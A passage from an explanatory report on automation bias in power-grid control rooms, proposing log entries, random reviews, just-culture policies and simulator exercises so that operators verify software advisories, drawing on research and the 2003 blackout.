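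*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't look at contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it and follow the software anyway. Naming the source in the log entry makes weak bias visible. Writing down the reading and whether it agrees with the advisory makes strong bias harder, because the operator has to put the contradiction into words. This design is plausible, but nobody appears to have compared it with codes or free text in a control room.

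### Should operators decide before they see the advisory?

Operators might be less influenced by the software if they form their own opinion first. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a record for accountants that begins with an independent estimate, followed by the AI's output with links to its sources, the accountant's verification, and a conclusion. They have not tested whether the record improves accountants' judgement, and they warn that an accountant may become attached to a mistaken first estimate.

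*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that directly tested the timing of advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 participants saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. On pairs where the AI was right, though, participants did significantly worse when they had to ask for its answer, because they made more mistakes on the pairs where they didn't ask.

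More output from the same tool is a poor substitute for verification. In the second experiment, participants always saw the AI's answer but could request a score for how similar the faces were. Those who requested the score performed worse when the AI was right, apparently because they requested it when they already doubted the answer, and the score did not change their minds.

The third experiment is closest to Huang and colleagues' proposal. For one set of pairs, its 86 participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own, and could then change their decision. For another set, they saw the AI's answer from the start.

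| Wrong decisions per 100 | Advice from the start | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58 | 4.01 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12 | 0.90 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and saw no advice | – | 1.92 |
| Total | 7.70 | 6.83 |

The difference between the totals is not significant. Participants accepted correct advice about 94% of the time when they saw it from the start, but only about 59% of the time (calculated from the published shares) when it contradicted them. Part of this gap arises because they saw late advice only for pairs on which they had already reached the opposite answer. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but also makes people disregard more correct advice.

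The third row of the table, where the participant and the AI made the same mistake, matters most for a grid. They agreed, so nothing prompted the participant to check again. In the breaker example, an operator who formed his own view from the contingency analysis would have agreed with the dispatch tool, because the analysis and the tool used the same faulty state estimate. If the form appeared only after a disagreement, the operator would not have seen it.

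Hiding advisories from operators seems unwise when 199 in 200 advisories are right and a late response can be dangerous. Few operators could compute a dispatch for a whole network without help, whereas most people can compare two faces unaided. A more modest rule is to show the advisory at once and ask the operator for the evidence before they accept or reject it. The word "Verify" had no effect in Skitka's crew experiment, but a field for a meter reading specifies what the operator should check.

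### Which advisories need an entry

Suppose that checking an advisory and writing the entry together take three minutes. In the invented control room, doing this for all 40 advisories would take 120 minutes of a 720-minute shift, or about 17%. Doing it only for the six high-consequence advisories would take 18 minutes, or 2.5%.

| | All advisories | High-consequence only |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per shift | 120 | 18 |
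| Share of the shift | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Hours per year | 1,460 | 219 |
| Wrong advisories among them per year | 146 | about 22 |
| Hours of checking per wrong advisory | 10 | 10 |

The last row is the same in both columns because the invented error rate is the same for both groups. Limiting the requirement to high-consequence advisories therefore doesn't find errors more efficiently. The limit makes sense because errors in those advisories do more damage, and because a check every 18 minutes would interrupt other work all day. The Saudi figures suggest what operators might write if the form appeared that often.

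Someone has to decide in advance which advisories count as high-consequence. The rule should depend on what could happen to the grid if the advisory were wrong, such as an overloaded line or an interruption of supply. It should not depend on the tool's confidence, because the tool can report high confidence even when it has received a false breaker status. Operators should not classify advisories case by case either, since they could easily avoid the form by calling an advisory routine.

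The company might also select two routine advisories per shift at random, to learn whether any belong in the high-consequence group. A form triggered by advisories can't catch omission errors, so another entry could record a check that the operator makes once per shift, at a time he chooses. He would compare a few meter readings with the state estimate in a part of the grid that no tool had flagged. At three minutes each, these additions would bring the total to 27 minutes, or 3.75% of the shift. Neither suggestion has been tested experimentally.

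Averages also don't show the worst case. If all six high-consequence advisories arrived within half an hour, the checks would take 18 of those 30 minutes.

### Entries for the false breaker status

The table shows a poor entry and two good ones for the breaker example, in which the software wrongly treats the North line as out of service. The last column is for the second operator, who has no working flow meter.

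| Field | Poor entry | Good entry, advisory rejected | Good entry, advisory accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 14:00, shift 80 MW to protect South | 14:00, shift 80 MW to protect South | 02:00, shift 80 MW to protect South |
| Key assumption | South would overload | North is out of service | North is out of service |
| Independent evidence | Contingency analysis reviewed | Flow meter on North, 14:01 | None available: meter out of order, substation did not answer at 02:03 |
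| What it showed | OK | 150 MW, contradicts the advisory | Unresolved. No outage scheduled for North |
| Decision and reason | Accepted per dispatch software | Rejected. An open line can't carry 150 MW | Accepted. Extra fuel cost is better than a possible overload |
| Follow-up | None | Asked substation to confirm breaker position, reported false status | Call substation again at 02:30, reverse if breaker is closed |
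| Time saved | 17:45 | 14:02 | 02:05 |

**Advisory.** The software can fill in the time, the tool and the recommendation. Operators should not spend effort copying what the system already knows.

The **key assumption** is the fact that would make the advisory wrong if it were false. The poor entry gives the predicted overload, which is the tool's conclusion. An operator who has not noticed North's status can't name the right assumption, so the software should list, next to the advisory, the lines it treats as out of service. The list might also help operators as the lesson about errors helped Skitka's students.

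**Independent evidence.** "Contingency analysis reviewed" is true, but that analysis is not independent. The accepted entry shows that "none available" can be a good answer if it is true and the operator says what she tried.

In the **What it showed** field, the operator enters a number rather than "OK" so that the entry can be compared with the archive. The operator also records whether the evidence agrees with the advisory.

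One sentence is enough to record the decision and the reason, if it connects the evidence to the decision. The first operator's phrase, "per dispatch software", does not do this, because it could apply to any advisory.

For any unresolved question, the log entry should give a time and an action for following up. Given what Slight and colleagues found about promised monitoring, the software should remind the operator at 02:30 and record whether she made the call.

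**Time saved.** The software records this automatically. The poor entry dates from the end of the shift, almost four hours after the decision.

The poor entry would meet the requirements of many existing logs because it correctly records what happened. A reviewer who read only this entry would have no reason to suspect an error.

### Who reads the entry

In the antibiotic trial, any clinician who later opened the patient's record could see the justification. For grid operators, the similar reader is the colleague who takes over at the end of the shift. That colleague needs to know that the breaker position on North is still unconfirmed, so the entry has a practical use besides accountability. Operators may also write more honest entries for this reader, since a colleague who relies on a false reading will probably complain.

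The engineers who maintain the advisory tools should receive every entry in which evidence contradicted the advisory. Samal and colleagues note that override reasons can help identify faults in alerts. One of their doctors overrode the kidney alert with the comment "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease). *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a badly designed alert that told doctors to review a patient's home medications when they entered the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. Holding doctors accountable for their responses would not have made that alert useful. If operators keep overriding an advisory for the same reason, someone should examine the tool before questioning the operators.

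The engineers should also tell the operator what they found. An operator who learns that his meter reading exposed a faulty contact has a reason to write the next entry carefully.

### Entries drafted by a language model

A language model could write the justification from the advisory and the displays the operator had opened. This would save time, but the written reason would no longer come from the operator's own thinking, which it is supposed to record. No experiment appears to have tested AI-drafted justifications for accepting or rejecting AI advice.

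The nearest evidence comes from a different writing task. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people each completed eight tasks, writing answers to questions about a company's personnel policies with the help of a reference document and a language model's suggested answer. Some versions of the task included steps meant to make people think before using the suggestion. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Those who relied too much on the model's text produced worse answers.

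An operator might likewise type "North is carrying 150 MW" and leave in place the model's next sentence, which justifies the redispatch on the grounds that North is out of service. The entry would then contain both evidence of the error and a fluent justification for ignoring it. A model could also mention the flow on North because the display was open, even if the operator never looked at it. Fluent entries would make it harder to recognize operators who don't check.

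Until someone tests this, software should fill in only the facts it records itself, such as the time and the megawatts. The operator should enter the evidence, the reading and the reason. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest also using software as "reflection machines" that prompt people to think critically about a recommendation. In the breaker example, such a tool might ask which reading would show that North was really open. The operator would still have to work out the answer, but he may learn to dismiss the extra prompt.

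### What to suspend in an emergency

When a line is about to trip, the operator must be able to act without completing a form. Samal and colleagues used a hard-stop alert, which kept doctors from continuing until they responded. One doctor complained that it prevented them from starting the visit. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake, and earlier research had linked hard stops to this kind of error. An operator in a hurry could make a similar mistake with a breaker.

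The antibiotic pilot used a gentler design, in which clinicians could leave the justification box empty and the record then showed that they had given none. A control room could similarly use "no independent evidence recorded" as the default text and never block an action. The operator could fill in the missing fields afterwards, and the software would mark them as late.

In an emergency, the operator should be excused only from writing the justification. The operator still needs to check a second source if there is time, and the software should still store the advisory, the decision and the displays as they appeared, because the operator may later misremember them.

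Exemptions tend to spread to ordinary situations. Automated medicine cabinets on hospital wards have an override that lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that frequent non-urgent overrides were a common problem. Possible causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about when overrides were allowed. The review also mentions a proposal to tie each override to a stated indication.

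A control room can reduce this risk by linking the exemption to the state of the grid. The exemption might begin automatically when a measured flow exceeds its limit or the operator has less than five minutes to respond, and end when that condition ends. An operator could still declare an emergency himself, but the log would show how often he did so.

### How entries turn into boilerplate

Boilerplate is text that people reuse whatever the situation. Huang and colleagues warn that mandatory verification can become "ceremonial", which is likely when most advisories are right. In the invented control room, about 1,075 of the 1,080 high-consequence entries an operator writes in a year concern correct advisories.

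In the first weeks, an operator might write "flow meter on North, 0 MW, agrees with outage schedule". After three months he writes "flows checked, agrees". Nobody comments on either entry. By the end of the year he pastes the shorter phrase before opening the display. New operators learn the phrase from the log because it evidently satisfies the reviewer. If the reviewer then demands longer entries, operators will probably paste a longer phrase.

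A simple test for a single entry is whether the operator could have written the same words if the advisory had been wrong. "Flows checked, agrees" fails this test. "0 MW at 14:01" passes it, because on the day of the false breaker status the archive would have shown 150. Other signs appear only when someone compares many entries:

| Sign | How to find it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same wording again and again | Compare an operator's entries with each other and with colleagues' | The same line is congested every evening |
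| Evidence from a display the operator did not open | Compare the entry with the record of opened displays | The display was already visible on the wall |
| A reading that differs from the archive | Look up the measurement for that minute | The flow was changing, or he mistyped |
| Many entries saved together late in the shift | Sort entries by the time saved | A busy shift |
| More and more "none available", "other" or emergencies | Plot the monthly shares | Failed meters or a stormy season |
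| No entry in which evidence contradicted the advisory | Count such entries per operator | Few wrong advisories came up |

Each sign has a harmless explanation, so the reviewer should treat it only as a reason to ask a question. The comparison with stored data is the most informative, since people's own reports of checking were unreliable in *Check the box!*.

The last sign is meaningful only over a long period, because contradictions are rare. In a month of 15 shifts, an operator would receive 90 high-consequence advisories, of which 0.45 on average would be wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance of receiving no wrong advisories that month is about 64%, so a month without contradictions is normal. Over a year, the average rises to 5.4 and the chance of receiving none falls to about 0.5%. An operator who has recorded no contradictions for a year has therefore almost certainly accepted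 some wrong advisories, or rejected them without saying why. This assumes that the error rate is known and that independent evidence would have revealed the errors, and neither is certain on a real grid. The company should not set a target for contradictions, because operators could meet it by rejecting sound advice.

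## Reviewing decisions after events and on ordinary shifts

An odd log entry is only a reason for a reviewer to ask a question. How the reviewer asks it, and what the reviewer already knows when asking, may determine whether operators learn to check advisories or to protect themselves. Companies usually ask such questions in a post-event review, which examines what people and systems did before and during a disturbance or near miss. But many wrong advisories cause no disturbance, so someone also has to review ordinary shifts.

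### The order of a review

The order in which people receive information matters because some of it distorts their judgement if they get it too early. The sequence below is a proposal based on the research that follows, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole in a control room.

1. Save what the operator could see. The company copies the advisory, the measurements, the open displays and the phone recordings from the minutes around the decision before the archive overwrites them.
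2. Reconstruct the decision. The operator first describes what he looked at and what he expected. Then he and the reviewer compare his account with the stored data, since people can sincerely remember cues that never appeared, as the airline pilots did.
3. Judge the checking. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the advisory was right decides whether the operator looked for independent evidence, given the time he had, and writes this judgement down.
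4. Disclose the outcome and look for causes, with separate findings for the tool and for the person.
5. Send the findings to the operator and to the engineers who own the tool, and set a date for the engineers' reply.

The third step is difficult in the breaker example because a reviewer who sees 150 megawatts on a supposedly open line knows at once that the advisory was wrong. Whoever prepares the file can therefore hide the readings at first and show only entries such as "Opened the flow display for North at 14:01," which are enough to judge where the operator looked. The reviewer then sees the reading and judges how the operator interpreted it.

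In the fourth step, reviewers may find several causes for one event. ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2024), a presentation by one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, lists the cause codes used in analysing grid events, including design, equipment, individual human performance, management, communications and training. The false breaker status could receive four of these, because a contact failed (equipment), the estimator accepted its signal (design), the operator didn't look at the flow (human performance), and no rule required him to (management). A review that stopped at the operator would leave the problems with the contact and the estimator uncorrected, and they could mislead another operator.

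### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the original experiments. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while the others also read that one of the four outcomes had occurred.

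In one group of students, those who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Across the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. In another group, students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. A reviewer who knows about the faulty contact may likewise see the flow on North as the obvious thing to check, although it was one reading among many that afternoon.

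Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still overestimated what they would have known without it. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

However, attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025.

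Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is not evidence of the decision's quality. It differs from hindsight bias because it can occur when the evaluator knows the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

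Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people who each saw only one version, as a real reviewer would. The outcome's effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that outcomes should not count.

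An outcome is sometimes fair evidence of what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest that he knew of a risk, which is useful when the evaluator can't find out directly or suspects him of lying. Saving the displays weakens this reason for using the outcome, because the reviewer can see much of what the operator knew.

### Supervisors who mark down fruitless checks

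These experiments used students and online volunteers, but experienced supervisors show a similar bias. Auditors examine companies' accounts for misstatements, and their profession expects them to investigate anything suspicious. Brazel, Maksymov and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 senior auditors from two large firms to evaluate Sam, a fictional junior auditor. Sam notices that a division's revenue rose by 7% while its staff and production space shrank by about a fifth. He investigates and goes well over his time budget. Half of the seniors read that he found a misstatement, and the other half that he found an innocent explanation.

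| Average rating of Sam, from −5 to 5 | Reason for the extra work not in the budget file | Reason in the budget file |
|---|---|---|
| Found no misstatement | 1.63 | 1.67 |
| Found a misstatement | 3.17 | 3.35 |

Sam acted the same way in every version, but the seniors rated him about half as high when he found nothing. Zero meant "met expectations", so even the lower rating was favorable.

A written explanation citing the professional standards made no significant difference to Sam's rating (right-hand column). There was weak evidence that it made seniors somewhat more likely to see the extra hours as a normal part of the work than as lost time. About a fifth of the seniors misremembered whether the file had contained an explanation, but excluding those who failed the memory checks did not change the conclusions. A good log entry may therefore not protect an operator from a supervisor who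 knows that the check found nothing.

Talking to the supervisor beforehand doesn't solve the problem either. In the original study, *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), consultation improved ratings, but most of the gap in ratings between the outcomes remained. The International Federation of Accountants' summary, *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I Incentives and Time*, adds that the gap remained even when evaluators had approved the extra work. Auditors in the field also expected to be judged this way, which gives them a reason to investigate less.

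An operator might receive a correct redispatch advisory for the North line, open the flow display, phone the substation and accept the advisory three minutes later. The line was out of service, as the software assumed, so her supervisor sees a three-minute delay and no benefit. If he marks her down, or even asks disapprovingly why it took so long, he teaches her to skip the call next time.

Nearly every check in a control room also finds nothing wrong. In the invented control room, about 218 of the 219 hours a year spent checking high-consequence advisories go to advisories that were right. A supervisor with the same bias as the senior auditors would see almost all of that time as wasted. The parallel is an inference and may overstate the problem, since a three-minute check is much less of a burden than an audit that runs over budget. In an emergency, however, three minutes could matter more.

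Occasional rewards for checks that find nothing can backfire. *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors* (Shipman, 2021) reports three experiments in which auditors who were rewarded for costly scepticism that found nothing became less sceptical on later tasks with warning signs. Shipman thinks the auditors saw the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoided risking it. Supervisors should therefore treat every sound check as normal good work rather than give occasional prizes.

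### Sampling decisions that nobody complained about

Brazel and colleagues suggest that evaluators might judge more fairly if they saw several cases in which someone was sceptical and found nothing wrong, because they would learn how common this is. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary decisions would show them such cases. It would also lead operators to expect questions about automated advice they accepted, even when nothing went wrong.

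If the invented control room reviewed 5% of its high-consequence advisories, chosen at random after the operator had saved the entry, it would do 219 reviews a year, or about four a week. At 20 minutes each, they would take 73 hours. An operator handles six such advisories a shift, so there is a 26% chance that at least one would be reviewed, which is probably high enough for operators to take the prospect of review seriously.

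| | All high-consequence advisories | 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 4,380 | 219 |
| Correct advisories | about 4,358 | about 218 |
| Wrong advisories | about 22 | about 1 |

The sample provides almost no information about outcomes, because it will contain about one wrong advisory a year on average, and none in roughly one year out of three. A company could report a perfect year of sampled decisions even if its operators accepted every wrong advisory outside the sample.

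By contrast, every one of the 219 decisions shows whether the operator checked independent evidence. If reviewers find a real check in 80% of the sample, the rate for the whole year is probably between about 75% and 85%. The sample is too small to rank operators. With about four operators sharing the desk, each has about 54 decisions reviewed, and an individual result of 80% could easily reflect a true rate of 70% or 90%. These margins assume that reviewers can recognize a real check. Two reviewers could judge some of the same cases separately to test this.

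Random selection also helps hide outcomes from reviewers. When a review always follows a failure, the reviewer knows that something went wrong before he opens the file. If failures are mixed into a weekly batch of ordinary cases, he may not know which they are. This won't work after a large blackout, because everyone in the company will have heard about it, but the reviewer can still compare the operator's conduct with the random sample. If colleagues check recommendations in 80% of ordinary cases, accepting one unchecked was a lapse, but if they check in only 10%, the operator did what nearly everyone does and the problem extends beyond him.

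In addition to the sample, the company should still review all events, as well as every log entry in which evidence contradicted the advisory. It also needs to sample some periods in which the tools reported nothing. Otherwise the reviews will miss omission errors for the same reason the log does.

### What team debriefs can add

A debrief is a structured discussion of the participants' own recent performance. Two meta-analyses found sizeable benefits. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations, which means a typical person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of people who had none. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies of after-action reviews, the military name for debriefs, and found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

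These numbers are larger than most in this field, but they cover many kinds of tasks and measures of performance. Neither average separately measures whether people verified automated advice. Teams in simulated exercises also often learn quickly what they got wrong, while operators rarely do.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also count a session as a debrief only if participants take an active part, discuss specific events, use more than one source of information and aim to improve rather than to assess anyone. Their meta-analysis therefore doesn't support having a supervisor read out an operator's missed checks and note them for his annual appraisal.

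A control-room crew could spend ten minutes at a shift change discussing two of the week's four sampled decisions. The operators would first say what could have shown the advisory to be wrong, and then learn whether it was wrong. They should discuss good checks as often as poor ones. The company could use the anonymous total from all 219 reviews to judge whether the scheme works, without bringing scores into the discussion.

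### NERC's event analysis and compliance enforcement

North American companies already take part in an external process for learning from larger disturbances. NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) sets out six steps. The company classifies the event and notifies its regional body, they plan the analysis together, and the company submits a brief report. Serious events also require a full report on the sequence, causes and corrective actions. The company then drafts any lessons for the industry, and NERC and the regional body close the case. ReliabilityFirst says the published lessons are completely anonymous.

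The process is voluntary, unlike the short notification that EOP-004 requires, and has a wider scope. One category covers a loss of monitoring or control that significantly affects operating decisions for at least 30 minutes. Its examples include unacceptable solutions from the state estimator or contingency analysis. The current version of the process, in force since January 2024, clarifies this category. NPCC (2023), the regional body for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, presented a footnote that defines monitoring to include the ability to receive relevant information accurately.

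The two-hour breaker example arguably qualifies, since the estimator used a false status the whole time. A company might respond that one wrong line didn't significantly affect its decisions, but it could still submit the case as a lesson, because NERC also invites reports of useful occurrences that don't fit any category.

However, a company can't rely on this process to prompt the first step of a review, which is saving the displays. The 2019 version provides for formal notices to retain data only for events in its higher categories, such as the unintended loss of 2,000 megawatts or more, so nobody outside the company will ask it to save the displays after a small event.

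Event analysis has a different purpose from compliance enforcement, which looks for violations of the standards and can lead to penalties, but information passes between them. A US company that takes part in event analysis accepts that its reports may go to government authorities on request. Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, considers events alongside compliance history and internal controls when it plans its oversight of a company. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter November 2025* (2025) explains that NERC and the regional bodies used their analysis of events to choose the risks that compliance monitoring would prioritize in 2026.

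An honest report doesn't necessarily lead to a fine, as the enforcement system favours companies that come forward. Under NERC's *Self-Logging Program User Guide*, approved companies that log their own minor violations get a presumption of faster handling. Still, a company's lawyers may reasonably worry about a file that details how an operator failed to check an advisory. This is another reason to keep coaching notes separate from compliance records, as far as the law allows. The company also shouldn't promise operators confidentiality it can't guarantee.

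### Blame, confidential reports and sanctions

Aviation offers stronger protection to individuals who report safety problems. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew descended too early. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning had stayed within United. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports.

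The FAA generally won't impose a penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA may still record that a violation took place. NASA's role matters because it collects the reports but has no power to punish. NERC's event analysis document offers companies confidentiality but no comparable waiver of penalties, and it doesn't address individual operators.

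Denmark's experience suggests that fear of punishment can keep many incidents from being reported. In 2001 a Danish law introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, says that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Much of that increase may reflect new forms and publicity, or reports of trivial matters. The rise in reports of aircraft coming too close to each other, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, is more convincing. Such incidents are unlikely to have suddenly tripled, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them. This is a before-and-after comparison in one country, though, and the law changed several things at once.

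Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found a similar pattern in eight hospital units. Units with better leadership and relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses were more willing to discuss them. The correlation is only suggestive with so few units, but it is a reason not to read a rise in reported mistakes as a decline in performance. If entries such as "I accepted this without checking" become more common after a control room starts its reviews, that could be a good sign that operators are more willing to discuss their mistakes.

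There is also a serious case for sanctions. An operator who invents a meter reading deceives the colleague who takes over from him, and a kind conversation may not stop him. It is also unfair to operators who do check if others can ignore the rule without consequence. Penalties can work, at least when they fall on companies. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplace safety inspections that California had assigned at random, and found that the inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%. Inspectors could impose fines, but the study can't separate the effect of fines from that of the inspectors' advice.

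The case against sanctions is strongest for honest mistakes. The threat of punishment may make operators more careful in general, but it can't otherwise stop them from overlooking a reading, and it can easily discourage them from reporting the mistake. Sanctions imposed only after visible harm will also miss most cases in which operators accept automated advice without checking it, and will punish the few operators who were unlucky.

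Just culture is an attempt to keep both arguments. The term, which James Reason made popular in the 1990s, describes an organization that doesn't punish honest error but does draw a line at unacceptable conduct. A version by David Marx distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, which might look like this in a control room:

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Opens the North display but misreads the flow | Support the operator and improve the display |
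| At-risk behaviour | Has stopped checking because the tool is nearly always right | Coach the operator and find out why the habit formed |
| Reckless behaviour | Writes "0 MW" without looking | Discipline |

Automation bias mostly belongs in the middle row. Reason also describes a substitution test, in which reviewers ask whether a comparable colleague would have done the same in the same situation. Reviewers usually have to guess, and hindsight can distort the guess, but the random sample shows how often colleagues actually did the same.

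A reasonable policy is to discipline operators only for false entries and deliberate disregard, and to publish that rule before the first review. Someone other than the regular reviewer should decide whether to discipline an operator. This will sometimes be hard to judge, because an operator may have pasted a phrase out of laziness or to deceive.

### The 2003 blackout as a test

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation, *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004), describes two failures of software that operators depended on.

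At FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, the alarm and logging software stopped shortly after 14:14 without warning the operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was happening. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators did not realize until about 15:42 that their alarms were not working. The loss of another line just before 16:06 started the uncontrollable spread of outages.

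Meanwhile, MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy's area, lacked a working state estimator for most of the afternoon. Its model showed an Indiana line in service when it was out. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs to fix the problem, corrected the line's status and forgot to turn the runs back on. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but by then the model had the wrong status for another line. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

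A form that appears with each advisory would not have helped at FirstEnergy, because no alarm came. Automatic records might not have helped either, since the logging function failed along with the alarms. The once-per-shift comparison of meter readings suggested in the previous section would probably have missed the outage too. A line had been out for about 37 minutes when the operators noticed the alarm failure, and a single check at a random time in a 12-hour shift would fall in that window about 5% of the time.

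A better opportunity came at 14:32, when the neighbouring utility AEP called to ask about a line between the two companies that had briefly disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it. If they had been required to log this contradiction and follow it up, someone might have tested the alarms. The call came 33 minutes before the first of the three lines failed and more than an hour and a half before the uncontrollable spread. At MISO, a follow-up entry with a reminder could have prompted the analyst to restart the automatic runs. These are the most plausible benefits of a better log, but it's easy to pick out the one important phone call in hindsight.

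Reviews on ordinary shifts might have helped more, because they could have started months earlier. A reviewer who asked operators how they would know if the alarms had stopped would have exposed a weakness that existed every day. The technicians who restarted FirstEnergy's failed servers that afternoon did not check with the operators that the alarms were working, and a review of an earlier, harmless computer failure might have revealed the same gap. Logs and reviews would not have fixed the problem of untrimmed trees, though. The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, which would have limited what its operators could do with a timely warning.

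The Task Force's first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for noncompliance. The standards had been voluntary, and both FirstEnergy and MISO had violated them. Congress made them enforceable in 2005. This supports sanctions against companies that neglect their tools, training or tree trimming, but it is much weaker support for punishing operators whose alarms didn't sound.

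The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 adds little on this question. In October 2025, an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report that describes a chain of rising voltages and disconnecting generators. This account doesn't depend on an operator having trusted a wrong advisory or a silent alarm, so it is not evidence for or against automation bias. To provide such evidence, investigators would have to list the advisories operators received before a blackout and state what the operators compared each one with.

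## Training operators under the scheme and measuring its effect

A simulator exercise can both teach operators to check advisories under the new scheme and measure whether the scheme works. Instructors decide beforehand which advisories are wrong and can record every display an operator opens, whereas investigators of a real disturbance have to reconstruct which advisories were wrong and what the operators compared them with. Teaching and measurement partly conflict, because an exercise that teaches well changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

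### An exercise with deliberate errors

The exercise proposed below has 30 advisories and takes two sessions of about two hours each. Five of the advisories are seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong advisories that instructors include to see whether the operator catches them. Nobody appears to have tested the exercise with grid operators.

1. Experienced operators write the cases. For each advisory, they list the independent evidence that would confirm or contradict it. One seeded error could be the false breaker status, with 150 megawatts flowing on a line that the software treats as open. They also add two problems that the software doesn't report, to test for omission errors.
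2. Before the first session, the instructor announces that some advisories may be wrong and that operators will have to explain how they used each one to a respected colleague from another crew.
3. The operators work through the advisories alongside ordinary alarms and phone calls. An instructor plays the substation and the neighbouring control room, so operators can check an advisory by phone.
4. Before accepting or rejecting an advisory, the operator names the independent evidence and enters what it showed, on the same form as in the control room. In a few urgent cases he may act first and write afterwards.
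5. After the last advisory, the instructor stops the simulation and asks the operator what he looked at and what he saw.
6. In the debrief, as in a post-event review, the operator and his colleague discuss the checks before the instructor reveals which advisories were wrong.
7. The operators repeat the exercise some months later with new cases.

New cases are necessary because people remember old ones. In the pilot study of the recommender ACAT, Wenskovitch and colleagues gave their participant the same scenarios with and without the tool. He solved one scenario from memory, and his completion time for it was recorded as zero seconds.

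One advisory in six is wrong in this exercise, compared with one in 200 in the invented control room. At the real rate, an operator would need to work through 1,000 advisories, or 25 shifts, to encounter five errors. Operators will probably be more alert in the exercise than at their desks, so the results are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how many errors operators catch in live work.

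### What people learn from seeing an aid fail

Seeded errors may improve checking even if nobody has to explain anything. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. The students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, and the instructors had told them to do so.

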